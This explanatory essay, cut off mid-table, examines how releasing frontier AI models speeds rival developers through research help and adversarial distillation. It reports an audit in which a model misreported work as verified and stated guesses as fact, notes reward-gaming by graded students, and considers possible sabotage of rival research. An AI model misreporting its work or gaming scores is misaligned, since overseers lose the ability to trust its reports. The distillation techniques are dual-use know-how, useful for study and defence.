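# How releasing frontier AI models can speed up rival developers

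## What does a developer hand its rivals when it releases a model?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, build such models. They recover the cost largely by releasing the models, either by letting the public use them through an app or a programming interface (API) or by publishing their parameters. Rival developers can then use a released model to help with their own AI research, and they can train their own models on the text it produces. A release may therefore speed up the companies that the developer is trying to stay ahead of.

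### How developers make a frontier model

In pretraining, developers adjust the parameters of a neural network (its weights) until it predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous body of writing and code. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but is a poor assistant. In post-training, developers train it further on smaller and more carefully chosen material, such as good answers to questions, worked solutions, and judgements about which of two answers is better. Much of post-training now consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task (such as fixing a faulty program), a checker scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

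All of this takes compute (chips, and the power to run them), data, researchers and ideas. The ideas are methods, such as which data to mix and which training recipe to use, and companies guard them closely. In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, studied the pace of progress inside Anthropic, and the company blacked out the details of what was driving it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster" (Boston 25 News, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

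*Keeping up with the GPTs*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, considers how a laboratory might compensate for having less compute than its rivals. The laboratory can find better algorithms and data of its own, copy the frontier laboratories' innovations, or use their models, for instance by training on text that those models generate. Epoch AI thinks that only the first approach offers a chance of overtaking the frontier, and that the other two mainly help a laboratory catch up.

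### Forms of access

How much a rival can borrow depends on how the developer gives access.

Developers keep some models for internal use. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic's researchers use one, which the company calls Model 2, to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks. Anthropic has no plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Rivals cannot send requests to Model 2. They know that it exists and roughly how good it is only because Anthropic chose to publish that information.

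A developer can also limit access to a few vetted partners. In its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic called the model its most capable to date, but it gave access only to a small group of trusted firms. It cited cybersecurity, because the model could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. The Ukrainian site iPress.ua, relaying a Bloomberg report in *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, pointed to two other considerations: Anthropic was short of compute, and a narrow release might make it harder for Chinese companies to train on the model's outputs. A partner that is itself an AI developer still gets everything an ordinary customer would get, so the protection depends on who the partners are and how well access is secured. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is,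 contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in April 2026 to obtain an access key and could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

General release, through an app or an API, lets almost anyone who pays use the model. The developer runs the model on its own machines and sends back text, so customers never receive the weights. The developer can also log traffic, refuse requests, close accounts, and hide the reasoning trace, which is the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. But a rival can still give the model research tasks and store its outputs.

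A developer can offer the same weights through more than one of these types of access. In a later system card, Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and others that concern the development of frontier language models. According to ai.rud.is, Mythos 5 is available by invitation only.

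A developer gives its rivals the most when it releases a model with open weights. An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) defines open-weight models as those that "anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure." A rival with the weights can run as many instances as it has chips for, without paying the developer for each request. It can read the whole reasoning trace and record the probability that the model assigns to every possible next word, whereas an API customer may see only the word that the model produced. It can also continue training from the published weights, which spares it the cost of pretraining. The developer cannot see any of this or take the weights back. The open letter describes much the same property as a benefit, since startups and universities can build on an advanced model without training one from scratch. That is accurate, but a licence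 to build on a model also helps competitors.

### Labour, training data and proof

A release can give a rival research labour, training data, and proof that a capability is possible.

Labour is the most familiar of these. The rival's engineers ask the model to write code, set up experiments, find errors and analyse results, as any other software company might. The value of this help depends on how good the model is at research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) described Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, as highly capable but not fully reliable at a wide range of tasks that would take a human specialist hours. The rival loses this help when its access ends, but it keeps whatever its staff built in the meantime.

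Releasing a model gives rivals training data, which they can store and keep even after the developer closes their accounts. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs or judgements of another, the teacher. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. The dispute is over adversarial distillation, where a developer does this to another company's model without permission, often through disguised accounts. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks that distilling from an API can help a laboratory catch up much more quickly than it otherwise would. He adds that most distillation is rather benign. In these cases, the laboratory uses a model to process and refine data it already has, using a lot of compute to get a small amount of high-quality text. Through an API, the model's developer supplies that compute, so a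 rival short of chips is in effect renting the developer's.

Proof that something can be done helps a rival differently, by saving it from searching in the wrong places. *Are open models catching up*, from SemiAnalysis, describes a repeating cycle. A frontier laboratory completes promising research, deploys a model built on it and jumps ahead, then other laboratories identify the key advances, reverse-engineer them and close the gap. Using the model helps with the reverse engineering, but much of the proof comes with the announcement. Anthropic, for example, published benchmark scores for Mythos Preview but gave only its partners access to the model. Withholding a model therefore keeps labour and training data from rivals far more effectively than it keeps them from learning that something can be done. Ideas also spread through papers, leaks and staff who change jobs. The focus here is on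 labour and training data because a decision about access directly controls them.

### Lead and uplift

The leader is the developer with the most capable model, and a follower is a rival trying to catch up. The lead is the number of months the follower needs to match the leader's present capability. Uplift is the factor by which AI help speeds up a team's research. A team with an uplift of 1.5 does in six months what would take it nine without AI.

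To see how the two interact, suppose a follower is nine months of unaided work behind the leader, and the leader finishes a model that gives any team an uplift of 1.5. These numbers are invented.

- If the leader keeps the model to itself, then after six months the leader has done nine months' worth of work and the follower six. The gap has grown to twelve months of unaided work, and the follower has no AI help, so the lead is twelve months.
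- If the leader releases the model on the first day, both do nine months' worth of work in those six months. The gap is still nine months of unaided work, but the follower now covers that distance in six. The lead is six months.

In this example, the release halves the leader's lead, even though there is no distillation and the follower closes none of the gap in work done. Both companies also move faster than they would without the model.

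The example applies the uplift to all of the work, but in practice some experiments have to wait for chips, however quickly an assistant writes the code. It also leaves out the head start a developer gets by using its own model before release. Anthropic, for example, deployed Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it, as it had with its other frontier models.

A company's rate of progress doesn't measure uplift either. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, Boston 25 News reported, and its researchers believed that AI help accounted for much of the change. That doesn't mean the uplift was two, because more chips or more staff would also raise the pace. McCandlish said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

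### Anthropic's own statement of the concern

The worry that a release helps rivals does not come only from outside critics. The February *Risk Report* was the first that Anthropic issued under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks. In Section 6.1, under the heading "Acceleration dynamics", Anthropic wrote that by developing powerful models it may enable other developers to do the same faster, and it listed three routes:

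1. Others may distil its models, which its terms of service forbid and which it works to prevent.
2. Its intellectual property may leak, or other developers may infer from studying its models how to improve their own.
3. It may accelerate the whole field, by showing that AI makes money (which draws in investment) and by reserving compute (which leads suppliers to build more of it).

Section 6.1 adds that even if Anthropic keeps the direct risks of its own models low, it may be accelerating others towards systems with similar risks, "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards." *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, an earlier Anthropic post that the section links to, says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to retain the original's protections. This is technically plausible because some protections, such as the classifiers that screen requests about biological weapons,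 run alongside the model and aren't part of the text that a student model learns from. But the claim is about Anthropic's competitors, so Anthropic has a commercial interest in persuading people of it.

Section 6.1's list of routes leaves out rivals who use Claude as research labour, although Section 2.4 of the same document says Anthropic expects the users of Opus 4.6 to include, in some cases, "other frontier AI developers." Anthropic may have left this out because it then thought the help was modest, since it judged the model far from able to automate research and development fully. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the report on automated research, though not Section 6.1. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low, and it accepted the conclusion only because other evidence, including its own evaluations, had since come in. Anthropic had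 added the missing route by August, when the acceleration section of its next report, as summarised by Zvi Mowshowitz (who blogs as thezvi) in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), included others using Claude to advance their own AI development, against the terms of service. Mowshowitz adds another route, that people push harder when they are behind, and he thinks this has had a large effect on OpenAI.

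Anthropic wrote in February that it "isn't obvious" whether accelerating AI development raises or lowers risk overall, and it listed reasons on both sides in a footnote. Faster development leaves less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous, to improve safety practices, and for society to adapt and regulate. But it may preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. It may also increase the chance that very advanced AI is built with something like today's training methods, which Anthropic considers less prone than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals. And very advanced AI may arrive before hardware becomes plentiful enough to allow even faster progress.

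The point about democracies is hard to reconcile with the rest of this section, because it supports acceleration only where the acceleration stays with developers in democracies. If a Chinese company distils an American model, the lead that Anthropic hopes to preserve shrinks.

Anthropic did not quantify these factors, which it called "inherently difficult to quantify or analyze" and "meaningful caveats" to its findings of low risk elsewhere in the report. It still concluded that its development and deployment to date pass a societal cost-benefit test. Because the size of these factors is unknown, they may or may not be enough to overturn that conclusion.

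To know how much a released model helps rivals, we need evidence on how much it helps their researchers and how much of its capability another model can gain by training on its outputs, which is called distillation. We also need to know how the release affects the developer's lead and the pace of the whole field. If using the leader's models only helps followers catch up, the leader stays ahead by a smaller margin. Parker Whitfill doubts that the leader is safe, because if each model helps to train its successor, a follower could use the leader's newest model to build the next one and overtake the leader while spending far less. That depends on whether the leader can stop customers from using its models this way, and what drawbacks that would have. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the United States Senate in April that some methods of preventing distillation could be counterproductive,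 for instance by making American companies less competitive.

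## How much faster can a rival do research with a released model?

An AI researcher has an idea, writes code to test it, runs the experiment, interprets the results and uses them to choose the next idea. How much a released model speeds up a rival depends on which of these steps it can do and how much the remaining steps limit the overall pace. Most of the public evidence is about Anthropic's staff using Anthropic's models, some of which rivals could not get, so we have to adjust it before applying it to other developers.

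### Which steps can models do?

Models have gone furthest in writing code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit and run programs. The figure counts lines, so a line that sets up a routine test counts as much as one that changes how a model learns. Staff disagree about the quality, but many think Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and is about as good now. On the most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, another copy of Claude judged whether the sessions succeeded, and it may miss some of the same mistakes.

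Models are also good at running experiments once someone has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small language model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. Anthropic repeated the test for its recent models in June 2026 because earlier runs had used a mixture of processors, and the Mythos 5 system card reports the new results. Opus 4, a model from May 2025, made the code about 4 times faster, Opus 4.7 about 51 times and Mythos 5 about 70 times. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.7 but made the code only 33 times faster, because it typically judged the result sufficient after one round of follow-up improvements and stopped. These ratios depend on how slow the starting code was, so they don't measure how much faster a real training run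 would go. But customers could buy access to Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and at this narrow job both far outdo a day's work by a skilled person.

Much experimental work is finding out why something broke. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than access to the computing cluster, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. Anthropic thinks this would normally have taken two to three days. Anthropic chose this example itself, and it also has examples that went badly.

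Many of Claude's bad mistakes involve analysis, or at least the checking that analysis depends on. Anthropic searched 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5 for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make, or that were plainly problems. In 41 of them (about 5%), Claude stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 (about 2%), it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In one case, Claude was monitoring a software release, checked for only one type of error, and reported that all was well. When it later investigated the resulting incident, it undercounted the errors by a factor of 20. Even occasional mistakes like these matter, because a wrong result that looks right can waste more time than the model saved. Anthropic also used Claude to find the mistakes, so it may have missed some.

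It is harder to test whether a model can choose the next idea. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A second Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared Claude's choice with the researcher's. It preferred Opus 4.5's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But Anthropic had picked moments when it knew the researcher could have done better. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Researchers don't know in advance which kind of moment they are in, so always following the model would mean giving up a lot of good ideas.

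Anthropic has also had agents (models that work through many steps by themselves) propose their own hypotheses, test them and share the findings. In April 2026 it set them an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing only as well as the weak supervisor, and 100% meant doing as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers scored about 23% in a week. The agents scored 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

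So agents can search very effectively for a high score once someone has told them what to score, but they are worse at deciding what to measure. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR gave it a more open-ended research task. In comments quoted in Anthropic's system card, METR reported that the model chose poor metrics of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects that last several weeks.

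### From faster steps to faster research

Suppose that a model does a share p of the work, and does it s times faster than people would. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up when only part of the work gets faster. If a released model handles 60% of a rival's research five times faster, that part takes 12% of the original total time. The other 40% takes as long as before, so the research takes 52% of the original time. The overall speed-up is 1/0.52, or about 1.92. Even an infinitely fast model would raise it only to 2.5, because people would still have to do the other 40%.

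This covers only the time people spend working. A researcher may have to wait days for a training run to finish, and a better coding assistant doesn't shorten the run unless it makes the training code more efficient. If waiting takes up 30% of a project's calendar time and the model speeds up 60% of the other 70%, then p is 0.42 and the speed-up falls to about 1.5.

Researchers can work on other projects while they wait for experiments, but those need chips too. Coding help may even lengthen the queue for chips, since people who can write experiments five times faster will want to run more of them on the same machines. At Anthropic, Claude now writes so much code that human review has become a similar bottleneck.

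Amdahl's law also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. In practice, they do more of the tasks that now take less time. A researcher who once thought hard about which test to run might now run ten quick ones. The estimates below differ partly because they account for this kind of substitution in different ways.

### How large is the uplift at Anthropic?

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or what the question meant.

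Developers have misjudged how much AI speeds them up before. In early 2025 METR ran a trial that randomly assigned which tasks open-source developers could use AI for. According to METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026), the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them about 20% slower. The slowdown itself is out of date, because the trial used models from the generation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The misjudgement is more worrying, although Kwa attributes part of it to the developers' inexperience with AI, and Anthropic's staff have plenty of experience.

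METR could not use a new trial to determine how much AI helps developers, because too many of them preferred to keep using it. It instead surveyed engineers and researchers, who estimated their own uplift at around 2x. The developers' reluctance to work without AI is some evidence that AI helps, but not of how much.

Anthropic's earlier surveys also have problems. When the company released Opus 4.5, heavy users reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. Hjalmar Wijk suspected that these figures were inflated, in a thread reposted on LessWrong. METR later reviewed the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and thought it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and how Anthropic had framed them.

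Ryan Greenblatt's estimate is much lower than the staff's. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he guesses that the uplift at Anthropic is about 1.55, or about 1.75 for research engineering alone, with low confidence in both numbers. He defines uplift as how much faster everyone at the company would have to work, at everything from coding to meetings, to make up for losing AI entirely. This is a demanding definition. Asking how long last week's tasks would have taken without AI usually gives a larger number, because some of those tasks wouldn't have been worth doing without it. Having four times as many employees would also be worth much less than having employees who work four times as fast.

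Differences in definition probably don't explain the whole gap between 4 and 1.55. Anthropic asked about projects that people would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded at least some of the extra tasks. I think the staff overestimated, but Greenblatt's figure is also a judgement, and he says better measurements could change his mind.

Kwa tried to avoid self-reports by working backwards from the amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Kwa starts with a standard economic model, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which

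research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If β is 0.5, and AI gives no help with anything except code, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Amdahl's law would give only about 1.8 for half the work done eight times faster. The Cobb-Douglas figure is higher because the model lets extra code stand in for some of the other work.

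Nobody knows how well code can substitute for other work in AI research. Kwa therefore varied a parameter called the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is higher when one kind of work can more easily replace the other. For each value, he worked out what must have happened inside Anthropic for it to produce eight times as much code.

| Elasticity (σ) | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Research uplift |
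|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1.0 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2.0 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The estimated uplift hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other research work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have shifted their time to other work, so coding must have sped up hugely for them to still produce so much code. If code is a good substitute, they will have spent more time on it, and a modest speed-up is enough. The larger speed-up happens to offset the poorer substitution almost exactly when code output grows by a factor of about 7.4 (the square of the constant e), which is close to Anthropic's 8. Kwa also rules out the extreme case in which extra code is useless without more of everything else, because code output could then have at most doubled.

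The weak point is the number 8, which Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. AI may write more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers who had worked both with and without AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it (a 95% confidence interval). Kwa reruns the calculation assuming that Anthropic's code is 1.83 times wordier than before and that AI helps less with high-stakes code than with routine code, and gets an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers may also write a lot of barely useful code because it has become easy and fun.

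Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5. Others at METR disagree, and no second person has checked the mathematics. An uplift between 1.5 and 2.5 for Anthropic's researchers in mid-2026 seems reasonable, though the evidence doesn't rule out a figure outside that range.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

When researchers become twice as productive, the company's models don't improve twice as fast, because progress also depends on compute. Greenblatt suggests that the pace of AI research and development is roughly

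labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where labour is the uplift and compute is the growth in the chips available for experiments. If the uplift is 4 and compute stays the same, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. He then attributes two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, which faster researchers can't provide. Overall progress therefore speeds up by 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75. The same steps turn his own estimate of 1.55 into a gain of only about 1.2.

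The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt finds it somewhat plausible that the labour exponent is as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7. With an uplift of 4, the result is about 1.3 at the low end and about 2.1 at the high end.

Anthropic's safety policy lists a sustained doubling of the pace of its AI progress that it can attribute to AI as one of the signs of dangerous acceleration. In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic judged that it was "well short" of this, and that the acceleration was concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment." It based this partly on internal measures that it doesn't publish in full, for competitive reasons. It also used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 and Mythos Preview 158.9, which Anthropic took to mean that progress had continued at its usual rate after the jump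 with Mythos Preview.

But an index of this kind lags behind, because a new model's score reflects the help its builders got from older models. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *Claude Mythos #3*, Anthropic credited the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research. He adds that this was a backward-looking test. Any benefit from using Mythos Preview itself would only show up some months later.

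Anthropic reported a larger effect in its August risk report, writing that AI made its internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Axios reported that the company was also less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had similarly concluded that AI researchers across the field were noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

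Kwa calculates from Greenblatt's formula that research and development would double in speed only when researchers worked about 3.5 times as fast as before. A company could therefore stay below Anthropic's threshold of doubled speed while its researchers worked at two or three times their old pace, which makes staying below it less reassuring than it sounds. METR made a related criticism of the February risk report, which it thought had missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

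Anthropic and Greenblatt disagree about how much uplift it would take to double Anthropic's overall progress. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40 if the observed uplift was 4. Greenblatt thinks about 5 would be enough, and he wants Anthropic to publish the reasoning behind its estimate or let a third party review it.

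### How much of this reaches a rival?

Anthropic's researchers get each model first. Kwa reports that their code output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when they probably had Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter, when they had Mythos Preview. On his simplest model, these figures imply uplifts of about 1.6 and 2.4. Both are probably too high because they are based on line counts. Rivals could not use Mythos Preview in the first quarter of 2026, so their uplift from Claude was presumably closer to 1.6.

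This advantage continued into the summer with Model 2, which Anthropic keeps for internal use. According to thezvi, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. The test seems noisy, since Mythos Preview had scored 54.8%, more than its successor, Mythos 5. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capability index, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress, though he suspects that this understates its value for internal work. Rivals also don't get the full capability of the released model for their research, because Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, passes requests about frontier model development to an older Opus model.

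A rival also pays more for the same help, because it pays the list price while Anthropic pays what it costs to run its own models. This matters most for projects like the one on weak supervisors, where the agents worked for hundreds of hours to get their result. Claude could fix the crashing training jobs because the engineer gave it access to the cluster. A rival that wants this kind of help from an API has to send its private code to a competitor's servers, unless it runs an open-weight model on its own machines.

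It is less clear how much a shortage of chips reduces the benefit. Under Greenblatt's formula, a rival whose researchers get an uplift of 1.5 does research about 25% faster, however many chips it has. But the formula assumes that labour can partly make up for missing compute. If it can't, a rival with few chips gains less than the leader, because its researchers already have more ideas than they can test. Greenblatt leans towards his formula for moderate changes, but he isn't certain.

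A follower has a real advantage because it is often repeating work the leader has already done. CORE-Bench tests whether models can reproduce published research by giving them a paper's code and data and asking them to rerun everything and confirm the results. According to Anthropic, success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Catching up with frontier companies is much harder than reproducing these papers, because the companies don't usually share their code and data. But the follower knows that the goal is achievable, often has a benchmark score to aim for, and doesn't need a model to choose the goal, which is the choice models are worst at making.

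We can illustrate this using Amdahl's law and invented numbers. Suppose a model speeds up 60% of the leader's work and 75% of the follower's by a factor of five. The leader then works 1.92 times as fast overall, and the follower 2.5 times as fast. Now suppose the leader spends 30% of its calendar time waiting for experiments, and the follower, which has fewer chips, spends half. The leader's speed-up falls to about 1.5 times and the follower's to about 1.4 times. So a follower could gain more or less than the leader, depending on how much of its work is imitation and how long it waits for chips.

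All of these figures compare a company that has AI help with one that has none. To judge the effect of a release, we should compare the released model with whatever the rival would use otherwise, which may be its own model. OpenAI, for example, sees reasons to develop automated research capabilities. If a company's own model makes its researchers 1.5 times as productive as they would be without AI, and a competitor's newly released model would make them 1.8 times as productive, the release makes them only 1.2 times as productive as they already were. A company with no good model of its own would gain much more.

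There is little direct evidence about what rivals do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in *When AI Builds AI* that information about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated their work in practice.

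In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic considered whether Claude might sabotage research at other companies with the resources to train frontier models. It thought this unlikely, partly because its terms of service forbid such companies from using Claude to develop competing models. But it gave no figures for how many of them use Claude in their research anyway or how much time it saves them, and a company breaking the terms would have good reason not to publish its own figures.

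## How does training on a model's outputs pass on its capabilities?

A company that breaks Anthropic's terms to get research help can also save Claude's answers and train its own model on them. Language models learn from examples, and a strong model can write good examples far more cheaply than people can. How much the company's model improves depends on which parts of the stronger model's work it is trained on, how good it already was, and what further training it gets.

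### Learning from probabilities and from text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software then picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities. Suppose a teacher model is continuing the sentence "The capital of Australia is" and gives Canberra a probability of 90%, Sydney 7%, and all other tokens a combined 3%.

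In the original form of distillation, the student learns to match all of these numbers. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean set it out in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), where they worked with systems that classify images and speech. For a language model, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) at one position in the text is

L_full = − Σ_v p_T(v) log p_S(v)

Here v runs over every token in the vocabulary, p_T(v) is the probability that the teacher gives to token v after the text so far, and p_S(v) is the student's probability. The loss is lowest when the two distributions are identical. From a single sentence, the student learns that Canberra is the likely answer and that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Toronto. Hinton and his colleagues thought that these small probabilities contained much of what the teacher had learned about which things resemble each other.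 They therefore used a setting called the temperature to flatten both distributions during training, which gave the small probabilities more influence.

An API customer usually receives only the token that the software picked. The student then trains to give that token, y, a high probability:

L_text = − log p_S(y)

This is the ordinary loss for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, so a follower needs no special software.

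Training on either loss leads towards the same student. Token v appears in the teacher's text with probability p_T(v), so over many samples L_text averages out to L_full. But text gives a much noisier estimate of the teacher's probabilities. Someone who holds the teacher's weights can read the 7% for Sydney directly. A customer would have to ask repeatedly, and after 100 requests the estimate would still have a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. In practice, the follower asks many different questions once or a few times each, and the student learns the patterns they share.

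Text also has the practical advantage that the follower can train any model on it. To compare probabilities token by token, the follower needs a teacher and student with the same vocabulary, or has to convert between their vocabularies.

### Graders, task writers and correctors

A teacher model can help train a student model without writing any of the answers the student learns to copy. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of frontier developers, lists such uses among distillation methods.

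When the teacher acts as a grader, the student writes several answers to a question and the teacher scores them for reinforcement learning. Judging an answer is often easier than writing one, so the student might eventually write better answers than the teacher would. It might also learn to write answers that score well without being good. Grading is also cheaper than writing answers, because API customers pay less for text the model reads than for text it writes. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At those prices, a 2,000-token answer costs about 8 cents to write and 1.6 cents to read, plus a little for writing the score.

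A teacher model can also write tasks for the student model to practise on. It might take a working program, insert a fault, and write a test that passes only when the fault is repaired. The student practises on thousands of such tasks, and the tests score every attempt. If the tests are sound, the teacher doesn't need to solve the tasks reliably itself.

Correcting the student's own attempts helps it learn to recover from mistakes that the teacher wouldn't make. A student that trains only on the teacher's text sees only the situations that the teacher gets into, so after such a mistake it has to continue from a position it has never practised. Even if a student goes wrong on only 1% of steps, 63% of its 100-step attempts will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^100).

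In on-policy distillation, the student writes the attempt and the teacher assesses every token in it. Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, describes a version in which training lowers the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. For an attempt y that the student has written, this is the average of

Σ_t [log p_S(y_t) − log p_T(y_t)]

where t counts the tokens, and both probabilities depend on the question and on what the student has written so far. The sum is large when the student confidently writes tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. An ordinary reinforcement-learning score may say only that a 3,000-token solution was wrong. With on-policy distillation, the student gets a signal at every token, including the one where the solution went astray.

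Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter student, which had already trained on text from larger Qwen models and scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip), while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours.

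Alibaba owned the teacher, so it could look up the probability the teacher assigned to every token the student wrote. A customer of a closed API usually can't do this, but can use a cruder method, such as asking the teacher to find the first mistake in the student's attempt and continue correctly from there. The student then trains on the corrected version. This passes on less information per attempt, but it still teaches the student to recover from its own errors.

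### Reasoning traces and records of tool use

Suppose a rival developer wants to train a small model to solve hard counting problems. If the training data contains only questions and final answers, the model must learn to go straight from a paragraph of text to a number such as 204. It can't do that calculation in one step, so it may memorise the answers or learn to guess. A reasoning trace from a stronger model includes the intermediate steps, such as working through a small case, finding that something was counted twice, subtracting the duplicates and checking the total. Each step follows closely enough from the previous ones for the weaker model to learn to predict it.

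The student also learns to reason at length before it answers. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer reasoning trace lets it do more computation on the problem. Traces can also show abandoned approaches and the reasons for dropping them, which a polished answer leaves out. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) says traces are especially valuable as training data because they include this information.

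For work on a computer, the equivalent is a record of tool use. An agent that repairs a program may open a file, run the tests, read the error message, change two lines and run the tests again. Someone who sees only the repaired file learns the fix, but the full record also shows which file the agent opened first and how it reacted when its first fix failed. When training on such records, the follower normally applies the loss only to what the teacher wrote, because the student needs to learn to respond to error messages, not to produce them.

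Developers can hide a model's reasoning traces, but when its tools run on the customer's machine, they can't hide the tool commands, because the customer's software has to receive each command to carry it out. OpenAI counts tool interactions, final answers and summaries of the model's reasoning as content that users normally see.

### How much capability transfers?

Early results suggested that student models mostly learned the teacher's style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using up to 150 million tokens of its output. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the imitators did much worse than ChatGPT on tests of factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. They had learned to sound confident and well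 organised, and the raters had trouble noticing that the content was weaker. Adding more imitation data barely improved these skills, whereas starting from a larger base model helped a lot. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that companies could protect a competitive advantage by pretraining powerful base models.

Less than two years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek got very different results with a teacher model that wrote out its reasoning. In its January 2025 paper introducing R1, DeepSeek describes assembling about 800,000 training examples. About 600,000 were reasoning problems with written-out reasoning, which DeepSeek kept only if it reached the right answer. It then fine-tuned open-weight Qwen and Llama models on these examples, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. For comparison, it trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement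 learning and none of R1's outputs.

| Model | How it learned to reason | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
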